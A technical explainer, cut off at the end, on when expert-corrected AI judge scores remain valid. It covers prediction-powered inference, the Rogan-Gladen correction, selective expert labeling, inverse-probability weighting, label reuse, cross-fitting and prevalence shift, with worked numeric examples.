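# When expert-corrected AI judge scores stop being valid

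## How expert labels correct a judge, and what the correction assumes

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates another model's outputs, either by scoring them or by accepting some and rejecting others. Developers use judges to grade factual answers, assess code and look for harmful content, mainly because expert review is slow and expensive, while a judge can review thousands of outputs at little cost. But judges make mistakes, often in a consistent direction (many favor longer answers, for instance), so a judge's average score usually differs from the average experts would have given. Survey statisticians have long used a correction for this. Experts label a small share of the outputs, and the analyst measures the average difference between the judge's scores and the experts' on that share, then shifts the judge's overall average by that amount to bring it closer to the experts'.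 The correction assumes that the judge's average error is the same on the expert-labeled outputs as on the rest.

The *evaluation pool* is the large set of outputs over which a study estimates the average expert verdict, and most of these outputs have only judge scores. The *calibration set* is the small set of outputs that have both a judge score and an *expert label*, the trusted verdict, usually a person's. The *residual* on an output is the expert label minus the judge score. If 1 means accept and 0 means reject, the residual is +1 when the expert accepts an output that the judge rejected, and −1 when the expert rejects an output that the judge accepted.

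The correction treats the expert label as the truth. Kim (2026) makes the same assumption in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, with human ratings as the gold standard and judge scores as cheap auxiliary data. Experts can be wrong or disagree with one another, and correcting the judge does not solve either problem. Arawjo (2026) points out in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that the method cannot create agreement among raters where none exists.

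In the example used throughout, an analyst randomly picks 200 outputs from a pool of 10,000 for experts to label. If the experts read the whole pool, they would accept half of it, so the true acceptance rate is 0.50. The judge has a *sensitivity* of 0.90, meaning it accepts 90% of the outputs experts would accept, and a *specificity* of 0.70, meaning it rejects 70% of the outputs they would reject.

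### Why the raw average is wrong

Of the 5,000 outputs that deserve acceptance, the judge accepts 4,500. It also accepts 1,500 of the 5,000 that deserve rejection. That makes 6,000 acceptances, a rate of 0.60 where the truth is 0.50. In general, with $\theta$ for the true rate and $p$ for the judge's acceptance rate,

$$p = (\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1)\,\theta + (1 - \text{specificity}).$$

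The expression in the first bracket is Youden's J. It equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge no better than chance, and here it is 0.60.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work through a judge with exactly these error rates. Its raw average is too high whenever the true rate is below 0.75 and too low whenever the true rate is above it, so no fixed discount would repair it. Comparisons suffer too. A model that improves from 0.50 to 0.60 moves the judge's rate only from 0.60 to 0.66, because J multiplies every true difference. (And that is the favorable case, in which the judge has the same error rates on both models.)

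Scoring more outputs does not correct the error in the raw average. With 10,000 scores, the usual 95% interval around that average runs from 0.59 to 0.61, which is narrow but centered on the wrong value.

A judge that agrees closely with experts can still lead to wrong conclusions. According to Kim, evaluators commonly collect expert ratings on a convenience sample, check that agreement with the judge passes some threshold, then discard the human ratings and report the judge's scores. Arawjo shows with real data how this goes wrong. A panel of six AI judges rated 860 student essays on four topics. On a random sample with human ratings, the panel reached a weighted kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.66, which is commonly classed as "substantial agreement". Statistical tests on the panel's scores then found a significant difference in quality between topics (p = 0.00019), but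 the trained raters' scores for all 860 essays show no significant difference (p = 0.47). The panel had overrated one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated another by 0.06, and with hundreds of essays, these errors were enough to make the difference significant. After correction with 30 human-rated essays per topic, it was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

In Arawjo's simulations of such ratings, the risk of a false finding was highest at agreement levels of about 0.80 to 0.90 for most agreement measures. A plausible reason is that when a judge's scores have little random noise, a small systematic bias is easier to detect and then appears as a real effect in the test.

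### Three ways to correct it

The simplest correction adds the calibration set's mean residual to the pool's mean judge score. Writing $Y_i$ for the expert label, $f_i$ for the judge score, $N$ for the size of the pool and $n$ for the size of the calibration set, the *difference estimator* is

$$\hat\theta_{\text{diff}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pool}} f_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{calibration}} (Y_i - f_i).$$

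Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) brought this estimator into machine learning in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. They present it as the basic case of a wider method, PPI, and credit survey sampling with the original. In the example, a typical calibration set holds 100 outputs that experts accept and 100 that they reject. The judge rejects 10 of the first group and accepts 30 of the second. The residuals are therefore +1 ten times, −1 thirty times and 0 for the other 160, with a mean of −0.10. Adding this mean to the judge's acceptance rate of 0.60 gives 0.50.

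The difference estimator takes the judge's scores at face value before it corrects them. *PPI++*, which Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) introduced in a paper of that name, gives them a weight $\lambda$ instead:

$$\hat\theta_{\lambda} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{calibration}} Y_i \;+\; \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pool}} f_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{calibration}} f_i\right).$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the estimator is the plain average of the expert labels, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is the difference estimator. Its variance is smallest when $\lambda$ equals the covariance of expert labels and judge scores, divided by $(1 + n/N)$ times the variance of the judge scores. In the example, this is 0.15 / (1.02 × 0.24), or about 0.61. Experts accept 75% of the outputs that the judge accepts and 12.5% of those it rejects, a difference of 0.625. The best weight is slightly below that difference because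 the pool is finite.

The *Rogan-Gladen estimator* comes from a 1978 paper on estimating how common a condition is when the test for it makes errors. It applies to yes-or-no verdicts and solves the equation for $p$ backwards:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{RG}} = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

The analyst estimates sensitivity and specificity from the calibration set and takes $p$ from the pool. With the example's true values, (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 is again 0.50.

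### Variance, intervals and coverage

All three corrections give the right answer when the calibration set is typical, but a real draw of 200 outputs is never exactly typical. If the analyst repeated the study many times with a fresh random draw each time, the estimates would scatter. Variance measures this scatter, and the standard error is the square root of the variance. Bias is the distance between the center of the scatter and the truth.

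For the difference estimator, the variance has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta_{\text{diff}}) = \frac{\text{Var}(Y - f)}{n} + \frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N}.$$

In the example, the residual is +1 or −1 on a fifth of all outputs, so its variance is 0.20 − 0.10², or 0.19. Dividing by the number of expert labels, 200, gives 0.00095. The judge scores have a variance of 0.24, and dividing that by 10,000 adds only 0.000024. The standard error is the square root of the sum, about 0.031, compared with 0.035 from the 200 expert labels alone. The 10,000 judge scores therefore cut the standard error by about 12%, much less than thousands of additional expert labels would have.

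A 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here roughly 0.44 to 0.56. *Coverage* is how often, over repeated studies, the interval contains the true value. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage, and one that contains the true value in only 60% of studies is misleading even if it looks sensible in any single report.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variances of all three estimators for yes-or-no verdicts. In large samples, PPI++ with the best weight has the smallest variance, the difference estimator has the next smallest, and Rogan-Gladen has the largest unless the judge is perfect. The table applies these formulas to the running example and to a much worse judge with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.50. That judge also accepts 60% of the pool, but its J is only 0.20.

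| Estimator | Standard error, example judge | Expert labels that would give the same precision | Standard error, poorer judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 0.035 | 200 | 0.035 |
| Difference estimator | 0.031 | about 257 | 0.044 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 0.028 | about 316 | 0.035 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.046 | about 116 | 0.171 |

Rogan-Gladen does worse here than ignoring the judge. Its formula divides by J, so errors in the estimated sensitivity and specificity distort the corrected score more as J shrinks. Lee and colleagues still prefer it because it stays unbiased under one kind of mismatch between calibration set and pool that biases the other two.

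The ordering also holds on real data. Chen and colleagues took human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models, for three pairs of models with 414 to 494 votes each. They had two judges predict the votes and used a random tenth of the votes as the calibration set. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals from PPI++ had close to 90% coverage and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. The difference estimator's intervals were 0.35 to 0.44 wide. Rogan-Gladen's intervals always contained the truth, but they were 0.76 to 0.96 wide and so spanned most of the range from 0 to 1. The raw judge average had zero coverage in three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, and nearly perfect coverage in another because the judge's errors happened to cancel.

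How much a judge can save depends on its correlation with the experts, $\rho$. Arawjo gives the number of expert labels to which a PPI++ estimate is equivalent as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2(1 - n/N)}.$$

The example has a $\rho^2$ of 0.375, which gives the 316 in the table. Even an infinite pool would raise that figure only to 320. Kim expresses the same limit as a minimum number of labels. To match the precision of $n^*$ expert labels, a study needs at least $n^*(1-\rho^2)$ of them, however many outputs the judge scores. Arawjo's rule of thumb is to aim for a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 and to drop the judge below about 0.2, so the example's judge is borderline.

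*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) found a limit on how many expert labels a judge can save, which matters when the evaluated model is among the best. According to *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026), a judge that is only as accurate as the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of expert labels needed. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) treats checking outputs directly and calibrating a judge as competing uses of one budget, and which is better depends on the judge and the cost of each kind of review.

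PPI++ is a safe default only with enough expert labels. It should give a useless judge a weight near zero, but the analyst has to estimate that weight from the same few labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues write that its intervals always improve on those from expert labels alone, but that guarantee holds for large samples. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that for normally distributed data, PPI++ beats the expert labels alone only if the judge's correlation with them exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of expert labels. That threshold is 0.07 with 200 labels, which almost any judge would clear, and 0.24 with 20.

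More worryingly, on a protein-structure dataset where predictions and true labels had a correlation of 0.81, PPI++ intervals from 20 labels contained the truth 87% of the time, less often than the wider intervals from the labels alone. The problem is minor with 200 labels. The proposed remedy is to set the weight using half of the labels, compute the estimate on the other half, then swap the halves and average the two estimates.

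### The condition for validity

So far the experts have labeled a random sample. What happens when they have not follows from a little algebra. Write $r_i = Y_i - f_i$ for the residual and a bar for an average. On every output the expert label equals the judge score plus the residual, so the true rate in the pool is

$$\theta = \bar f_{\text{pool}} + \bar r_{\text{pool}}.$$

The difference estimator uses the calibration set's mean residual where the pool's should stand:

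$$\hat\theta_{\text{diff}} = \bar f_{\text{pool}} + \bar r_{\text{calibration}}.$$

Subtracting one line from the other leaves

$$\hat\theta_{\text{diff}} - \theta = \bar r_{\text{calibration}} - \bar r_{\text{pool}}.$$

The error of the estimate is the mean residual in the calibration set minus the mean residual in the pool. This is exact for any single study, and the bias is the same difference averaged over repeated studies. For PPI++, the same formula holds with $Y_i - \lambda f_i$ in place of the residual. When $\lambda = 0$, the estimate doesn't use the judge at all, but an unrepresentative expert sample still gives a wrong average.

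A random draw makes the two means equal on average, however good or bad the judge is. A poor judge therefore makes the estimate less precise but not invalid. The poorer judge in the table has the same mean residual of −0.10, and the difference estimator still centers on 0.50 over repeated random draws. However, its standard error is 0.044, which is larger than with the expert labels alone. When the calibration set is small and the pool is large, the difference estimator is more precise than the expert labels alone if the variance of the judge scores is less than twice their covariance with the expert labels (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026, *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*). The original judge narrowly meets this condition (0.24 against 0.30), and the poorer one does not (0.24 against 0.10).

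The correction is also biased if the mean residual in the calibration set differs from the mean over the pool. The original judge's mean residual over the pool is −0.10, but suppose the experts happened to receive outputs that are easier to judge, where it is −0.05. The corrected estimates would then center on 0.55 instead of the true 0.50. The residuals in the calibration set vary about as much as before, so the analyst would still compute a standard error of about 0.031 and report an ordinary-looking interval of something like 0.49 to 0.61. Over repeated studies of this kind, such intervals would contain the true value only about 64% of the time.

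More labels of the same kind reduce coverage further. With 800 labels, the standard error falls to about 0.016 and coverage to about 13%, because the interval narrows around the wrong value. The usual interval accounts for random sampling error, but not for an error that would recur in every repetition of the study.

Tuning the judge on the calibration set can also create such a gap. When a developer adjusts the judge's prompt until it matches the experts on that set, the residuals there shrink, but those in the pool may not shrink as much. If they don't, the correction is too small. Arawjo considers even informal adjustments, such as rewording the prompt after reading through the disagreements, a breach of the correction's assumptions, and advises tuning the judge on a separate set of labeled outputs.

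Song and colleagues list both requirements among the method's core assumptions: labeled and unlabeled outputs must come from the same population, and the prediction model must be built on other data. They consider both largely untestable in practice. In the identity, the pool's mean residual depends on expert verdicts that nobody has collected, so a calibration set of any size cannot by itself establish that the gap is zero. The main evidence has to come from how the study chose which outputs its experts labeled.

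## Choosing which outputs the experts label

In the running example, the analyst drew 200 outputs at random, so every output in the pool had the same 2% chance of reaching an expert. Many studies instead send experts outputs with borderline judge scores, send them outputs that users complained about, or let them pick from a queue. Statisticians who study missing data classify such designs by which factors affect an output's chance of being labeled.

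| Design | What the chance of a label depends on | How it typically arises |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random (MCAR) | Nothing about the output | The analyst draws outputs with a random number generator |
| Missing at random (MAR) | Only features the study has recorded, such as judge score, topic or length | The analyst sends experts more of the outputs with borderline scores |
| Missing not at random (MNAR) | The expert verdict itself, even among outputs with the same recorded features | Users report bad answers, or experts skip items they find hard |

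Expert labels are "missing at random" when any two outputs with the same recorded features have the same chance of being labeled, whichever way the expert would rule. The name is misleading because outputs with different features can have very different chances.

Which row applies to a study depends partly on what the study recorded. If experts tend to skip long outputs and the study recorded length, the labels are missing at random. If experts instead skip claims that are hard to check, those claims are wrong more often, and the study did not record that difficulty, the labels are missing not at random, even though the experts behaved in much the same way.

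*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) gives examples of the same problem in lending, hiring and medicine, where outcomes are known only for approved borrowers, hired applicants and patients whom doctors chose to test. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes language model evaluation in which human supervision yields reliable positive verdicts but leaves most other outputs unlabeled. Its method corrects the judge using unlabeled outputs that resemble the verified positives, so it relies on an assumption about resemblance instead of random sampling.

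The difference estimator does not work with labels of this kind. If the calibration set held only outputs that experts accept, the example's judge would have rejected a tenth of them, so the mean residual would be +0.10 and the corrected rate 0.70. If it held only justified complaints about outputs the judge had accepted, every residual would be −1 and the estimate would be −0.40, which is impossible for a rate.

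### Weighting by the chance of a label

Unequal chances do no harm if the analyst knows them. Let $\pi_i$ be the chance that output $i$ receives an expert label. The inverse-probability-weighted version of the difference estimator is

$$\hat\theta_{\text{IPW}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pool}} f_i \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{calibration}} \frac{Y_i - f_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Each output enters the second sum with probability $\pi_i$ and weight $1/\pi_i$, so its expected contribution is its own residual and the sum is right on average. For example, a labeled output that had a 1% chance of being labeled counts as 100 outputs, because on average 99 others like it went unlabeled. When every output has the same chance $n/N$ of being labeled, the formula reduces to the ordinary difference estimator.

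Suppose the analyst worries most about outputs that the judge wrongly accepts, and so draws 160 of the 200 labels from the 6,000 accepted outputs and 40 from the 4,000 rejected ones. In a typical draw, experts reject 40 of the first group and accept 5 of the second. The plain mean residual is (5 − 40) / 200, or −0.175, which gives an estimate of 0.425. With the weights, each accepted output counts for 37.5 and each rejected one for 100. The correction becomes (500 − 1,500) / 10,000, or −0.10, and the estimate is 0.50 again. (The same device lets a study oversample flagged outputs in search of rare failures, and a related weight adjusts for a pool whose mix of outputs differs from the labeled set's.)

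The chances may even depend on earlier labels. Kluger and Bates (2026), in *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference*, let the analyst label in waves and use each wave to decide where the next labels would be most informative. An output labeled in the second wave must first have escaped the first, so its weight also divides by the chance of escaping. For two waves, with $I_i^{(k)}$ equal to 1 if wave $k$ selects output $i$, the weight is

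$$W_i = c_1\frac{I_i^{(1)}}{\pi_i^{(1)}} + c_2\,\frac{1-I_i^{(1)}}{1-\pi_i^{(1)}}\cdot\frac{I_i^{(2)}}{\pi_i^{(2)}},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are shares that the analyst fixes in advance and that add up to 1. This weight takes the place of $1/\pi_i$. The scheme is valid because a random draw still makes the final choice in each wave, with a chance that the analyst has computed and stored.

Some rules pick the outputs that are most useful to label. *Metric Match* (2026), for example, uses scores from several models to choose texts for human annotation, in order to measure how reliable a judge is. If such a rule is deterministic, the outputs it passes over had no chance of being labeled, so the chosen set can't support the weighted correction.

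Sometimes nobody set each output's chance of being labeled, and the analyst has to estimate it from the recorded features. Song and colleagues describe "doubly robust" variants of PPI for this case. The analyst models both the chance of a label and the expected verdict, and the estimate approaches the truth in large samples if either model is right. Both models still assume that labeling depends only on what the study recorded. Ulichney and Coston note that analysts cannot test this assumption directly with the observed data, though they can partly test whether every kind of output had some chance of being labeled.

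### Outputs with no chance of a label

Giving some outputs no chance of being labeled is worse than not knowing their chance. Suppose experts review only the outputs the judge accepted, perhaps because only those reach users. If the experts reject a quarter of them, the mean residual is −0.25. Adding that to the judge's mean score of 0.60 gives a corrected estimate of 0.35, when the true value is 0.50. The interval would run from about 0.29 to 0.41. The expert labels alone would give 0.75.

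The other two estimators fail more visibly. The judge gives every labeled output a score of 1, so PPI++ can't set its weight, which requires variation in those scores. Rogan-Gladen divides by Youden's J, which is zero because the judge's sensitivity on the labeled set is 1 and its specificity is 0.

Weighting doesn't fix the study. Each of the 200 labeled outputs now stands for 30 of the 6,000 accepted ones, and the weighted correction is −0.15, which gives an estimate of 0.45. That estimate relies on the assumption that the judge was right about every output it rejected, so it leaves out the 500 good ones among them. Without that assumption, experts might accept anywhere from none to all of the 4,000 rejected outputs, so the data are compatible with any true rate from 0.45 to 0.85.

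Giving some outputs a very small chance of being labeled is valid in principle but makes the estimate less precise. If 5 of the 200 labels went to rejected outputs, each would represent 800 outputs, and the estimate would move by 0.08 each time an expert overruled the judge. The standard error would be about 0.062, twice that of a plain random draw. Kluger and Bates therefore require every chance to stay above a fixed minimum and, because of the division in later waves, below a fixed maximum. The analyst can guarantee these limits by setting the chances, but not if experts choose their own items.

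### When labeling depends on the verdict

Now suppose every output can reach an expert, but experts skip 750 of the 1,500 bad outputs that the judge accepted, perhaps because each contains a plausible but false claim that takes an hour to check. Experts would label any other output if asked, so the labeled set represents 9,250 outputs. Its mean residual is (500 − 750) / 9,250, or −0.027, and the corrected estimate is about 0.57.

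Weighting by the judge's verdict, so that accepted outputs again count for 60% of the total, barely helps. It corrects the balance between accepted and rejected outputs, but the distortion is within the accepted group. Experts approve 86% of the labeled outputs that the judge accepted, compared with 75% of all accepted outputs in the pool. The weighted estimate is therefore 0.60 × 0.857 + 0.40 × 0.125, or about 0.56.

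| How outputs reach the experts | Labels alone | Difference estimator | Weighted by judge verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 160 accepted by the judge, 40 rejected | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Only outputs the judge accepted | 0.75 | 0.35 | Not possible |
| Experts skip half of the bad outputs the judge accepted | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

In the last row, the expert labels alone give an estimate closer to the true rate than either corrected estimate. The skipped items are exactly the ones on which the judge was too lenient, so the remaining labels make the judge look more accurate than it is and the residuals look less variable than they are. With 200 labels, the difference estimator's standard error falls from 0.031 to 0.026, and its 95% intervals contain the true rate in only about 21% of studies.

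Comparing the judge's acceptance rate in the labeled set with its rate in the pool is an obvious but weak check for selective labeling. Here the rates are 0.57 and 0.60, respectively. With 200 labels, the labeled-set rate varies by about 0.035 by chance, so a standard test at the 5% level would detect the difference in only about one study in six. Detecting it in four studies out of five would take well over a thousand labels. Even if the rates matched exactly, experts could have skipped good and bad outputs in proportions that left the judge's acceptance rate unchanged.

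Song and colleagues tested several methods under this kind of selection. They used MOSAIKS, a dataset that pairs satellite imagery with housing prices, and made homes priced above the 80th percentile ten times as likely to be labeled as the rest, so that top fifth supplied about 71% of the labels. They then estimated how price relates to features such as local income and road length. Ordinary regression on the labeled homes, the original PPI, PPI++ and three later variants all gave biased coefficients. Some estimates were close to the true values, which the paper attributes to chance. Because the selection was severe, the experiment is better evidence that any PPI variant can be biased by it than of how large the error would be in a typical study.

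### Bounding selection that nobody recorded

When labeling depends on the verdict, the labeled outputs can differ from the rest in any way. *Distribution-free predictive inference with instrumental variables* (2026) concludes that valid inference is then essentially impossible without additional information. One kind is an instrument, a recorded variable that affects whether an output is labeled but has no bearing on the verdict. How busy the assigned expert was that day might qualify.

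Without an instrument, an analyst can still use sensitivity analysis to examine how strong the selection would have to be to change the conclusion. Song and colleagues write that this method is well developed for missing data generally but not yet systematically integrated with PPI. For yes-or-no verdicts, the arithmetic is simple enough to do directly.

In the study with the skipped outputs, experts approve six of the labeled outputs that the judge accepted for every one they reject. If good outputs are $\Gamma$ times as likely as bad ones with the same judge verdict to be labeled, the true odds that an accepted output is good are $6/\Gamma$ to one. Here $\Gamma$ is 2, so the odds are three to one, which gives the correct 75%. The analyst doesn't know $\Gamma$, so they assume a limit on it in either direction, apply that limit separately to accepted and rejected outputs, and report the lowest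 and highest rates that result.

| Assumed limit on the ratio $\Gamma$ | Possible true rates |
|---|---|
| 1 (no selection within a verdict) | 0.56 |
| 1.5 | 0.51 to 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.48 to 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.42 to 0.69 |
| No limit | 0.01 to 0.99 |

Sampling error adds roughly 0.05 at each end. If the developer needed a rate above 0.50, the finding would no longer hold once good outputs were about 1.7 times as likely to have a label as bad ones. Judging whether that is plausible requires knowledge of the experts and their working conditions, because the labels can't show it.

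Good records make the range much smaller. Suppose the analyst had assigned 200 outputs at random and logged every skip. Experts would typically label 185 and skip 15, and the judge would have accepted all 15 of the skipped outputs. Each skipped output has a residual of either 0 or −1, so the mean residual over all 200 lies between −0.10 and −0.025, and the estimate lies between 0.50 and 0.575 before sampling error. This range requires no assumption about why the experts skipped outputs. Having a second expert label the 15 would eliminate it. Replacing each skipped output with an easier one and keeping no record is a serious mistake, because the labeled set then looks complete.

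### Labels used twice

Even with a random draw, tuning the judge on the calibration set can make the correction too small. In the extreme case, the judge memorizes all 200 expert verdicts, so every residual in the calibration set is zero, and so is the correction. If the judge's behavior on the rest of the pool hasn't changed, the study reports the raw rate of about 0.60 as though the experts had confirmed it.

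Real tuning usually stops well short of this. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains how the problem arises even when nobody trains a model. A prompt's agreement with the experts depends partly on which items happen to be in the labeled set, so a researcher who keeps the best of many prompts tends to choose one that scored well partly by luck.

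Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports that a judge scoring code quality from 1 to 5 matched the reference scores exactly on 80% of the 15 code directories used to tune it. With the same prompt, it matched on 51.9% of the full suite of 54. The full suite includes the original 15, so if the judge's scores on those stayed the same, it matched on only about 41% of the other 39.

Overfitting may not explain the whole gap between 80% and 51.9%. Senior engineers scored the 15 tuning directories, but a model calibrated to their scores labeled the other 39, so the source of the reference labels changed along with the sample. 80% of 15 is only 12 directories, so a few chance matches would raise the percentage noticeably. But 51.9% was the best result from six rounds of revision on the same 54 directories, so it may be somewhat too high as well.

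Song and colleagues measured how reusing labels affects confidence intervals in a cleaner test on the same housing data. They trained a price model on a set of outside labels plus the 1,000 labels they would later use for the correction. With 23,000 outside labels, the reuse did no visible harm: the 90% intervals had about 92% coverage. With only 1,000 outside labels, coverage fell to between 47% and 54% for three of the four regression coefficients, and the intervals were about a third as wide as those from labels alone. When they left the 1,000 correction labels out of training, coverage stayed near 90% or above. The harm therefore depends on how much the reused labels shaped the model. Changing a few words in a judge's prompt should do less harm than training on the calibration set, though it could still matter with 200 labels and dozens of attempts.

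Expert labels also serve as worked examples in the judge's prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied only the balance of accepted and rejected examples and found that a skew toward acceptance made the judge much more lenient. Measured accuracy rose by 26.8 points on the video question-answering benchmark NExT-QA and by 15.6 on a second, MSVD-QA, but the judge agreed with people no better than before. An equal skew toward rejection had no comparable effect. Labels collected mainly from good outputs would therefore make poor prompt examples as well as a poor calibration set. The paper recommends balancing the examples and averaging over at least four random selections of them. A fresh random calibration set would correct the remaining leniency on average, but the labels already in the prompt cannot be used for this.

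### Splitting the labels

Tuning on separate labels, as Arawjo advises, avoids the problem but leaves fewer labels for the correction. If the analyst in the example sets aside 40 of the 200 labels to tune the prompt and the judge gets no better, the standard error rises from 0.031 to 0.035, the same as using all 200 labels without a judge.

Ye, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, work out when the split pays. Let $s$ be the number of labels spent on tuning, and let

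$$R^2(s) = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(Y - f^{(s)})}{\text{Var}(Y)}$$

be the share of the variance in expert labels that the tuned judge accounts for. With a large pool, tuning and then correcting beats the plain average of all $n$ labels exactly when $R^2(s) > s/n$. The example's judge starts at an $R^2$ of 0.24. If tuning takes half of the labels, the judge has to reach 0.50 to beat the labels alone. To beat the untuned judge corrected with all 200 labels, it has to reach 0.62.

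A judge that scores every output exactly 0.2 too high is harmless, because the correction removes a constant error completely. Ye and colleagues therefore train the judge to minimize the variance of its residuals, rather than the usual average squared residual. In their experiments, this cut the variance of the final estimate by 22% to 42%.

They tested the approach on expert wine ratings, using a small model that predicted each rating from the text of a review. As the number of tuning labels $s$ grew, residual variance fell along a curve of the form $as^{-\alpha} + b$, where $b$ is the variance that no amount of tuning removes. From that curve they calculated that about 10% of 10,000 labels should go to tuning. A 10% share did give the narrowest intervals, though shares from 5% to 20% gave similar ones. The best share grows as the total number of labels shrinks, but with their fitted exponent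 of 0.318 it never exceeds about 24%. The method needed 48% to 54% fewer labels than a plain average for the same accuracy. With very small samples, however, adjusting the prompt and then correcting worked better than fine-tuning.

### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting avoids setting any labels aside for good. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, divide the labels into $K$ equal groups, typically 10, and train the model $K$ times, each time leaving out one group. Each version scores the group it never saw, and all the versions score the pool. With $f^{(j)}$ for the version trained without group $I_j$, the estimate is

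$$\hat\theta_{\text{cross}} = \frac{1}{KN}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sum_{\text{pool}} f_i^{(j)} \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sum_{i \in I_j}\left(Y_i - f_i^{(j)}\right).$$

Cross-fitting uses every label for both training and correction, but it computes each residual with a version of the model that wasn't trained on that label. Each version's expected average error is therefore the same on the outputs left out of its training as on those in the pool. This assumes that the labeled outputs were drawn at random, so cross-fitting fixes the problem of using labels twice but doesn't correct for skipped items.

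Cross-fitting can be worthwhile compared with splitting the labels. In a study of Amazon deforestation with as few as 319 field-verified labels, Zrnic and Candès used it to obtain narrower and more stable intervals than they got from either a split or the labels alone. *Residual Calibration via Local Feature-Space Refinement* (2026) compared all three ways of using 200 labels on a related task, making a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. The average mismatch fell from 0.33 when the same labels served both purposes to 0.10 with an even split, and only slightly further, to 0.08, with five-fold cross-fitting.

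Using several versions of the judge takes more computation and gives up some theoretical assurance. With ten groups, the example needs ten tuned judges and 100,000 scores for the pool, whereas a single judge needs 10,000 scores. Zrnic and Candès's method of estimating the variance also requires further training runs, 30 in their simulations. The versions share most of their training labels, so their errors are not independent. The usual interval is valid only if the versions approach a common average model as the number of labels increases. Zrnic and Candès acknowledge that this condition is hard to verify for complex models, though coverage was correct in their experiments.

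Every step that used the labels, including the choice of settings, has to happen separately within each group. Software can do this, but a person editing a prompt by hand can't do it ten times, forgetting a different tenth of the labels each time. A study with a hand-tuned judge therefore has to split its labels or collect new ones.

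## Checking that labeled and unlabeled outputs match

A random draw from the pool makes the labeled and unlabeled outputs alike on average. Many studies instead reuse expert labels from other sources, such as an old benchmark or last month's user traffic. Those labels may have been drawn at random, but from a different set of outputs. Lee and colleagues note that teams often build a calibration set in advance to study how the judge errs, and keep it fixed because labels are expensive. Meanwhile, new outputs arrive in batches, and the share of good ones varies between them.

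The two sets can differ in the mix of inputs (*covariate shift*), for instance if the pool has more legal questions or longer responses. They can also differ in the share of good outputs (*label shift* or prevalence shift), or in the judge's sensitivity and specificity. These differences often occur together, because a week with more legal questions may also bring more bad answers and more mistakes by the judge.

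### What each estimator needs

Each correction applies a different quantity from the calibration set to the pool, so each one fails under different changes. Lee and colleagues also include a *conditional-calibration estimator* in their comparison. It uses the calibration set to estimate the share of good outputs among those the judge accepted and among those it rejected, then combines the two shares according to the proportions of accepted and rejected outputs in the pool. Weighting by the judge's verdict is the same calculation. For yes-or-no verdicts and a large pool, PPI++ with the best weight gives nearly the same answer.

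| Estimator | What must be the same in both sets | If the mix of inputs changes | If the share of good outputs changes | If the judge's error rates change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference estimator | Mean residual | Valid if every kind of input has the same mean residual | Biased unless the judge is perfect | Biased unless the changes cancel |
| Conditional calibration, and in effect PPI++ | Share of good outputs among those accepted and among those rejected | Valid if every kind of input has the same two shares | Biased unless the judge is perfect | Biased unless the changes cancel |
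| Rogan-Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | Valid if every kind of input has the same error rates | Valid | Biased unless the changes cancel |

### When the share of good outputs changes

Suppose the calibration set comes from an older batch in which experts accept 70% of outputs, while the true rate in the pool is still 0.50. The judge's sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.70 in both the batch and the pool. Of 200 labeled outputs, 140 are good and 60 are bad. The judge wrongly rejects 14 of the good ones and wrongly accepts 18 of the bad ones, so the mean residual is (14 − 18) / 200, or −0.02, compared with −0.10 in the pool. The difference estimator adds −0.02 to the judge's acceptance rate in the pool, 0.60, and gives 0.58.

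The judge accepts 144 of the 200 labeled outputs, and 126 of those (0.875) are good. Of the 56 it rejects, 14 (0.25) are good. Conditional calibration gives 0.60 × 0.875 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.625, and PPI++ gives 0.626. Rogan-Gladen uses only the error rates, which have not changed, so it still gives 0.50.

A judge with fixed error rates has a mean residual of $(1-J)\theta - (1-\text{specificity})$ on outputs with true rate $\theta$. Writing $\theta_c$ for the true rate in the calibration set and $\theta_p$ for the rate in the pool, the error of the difference estimator is, on average,

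$$(1-J)(\theta_c - \theta_p).$$

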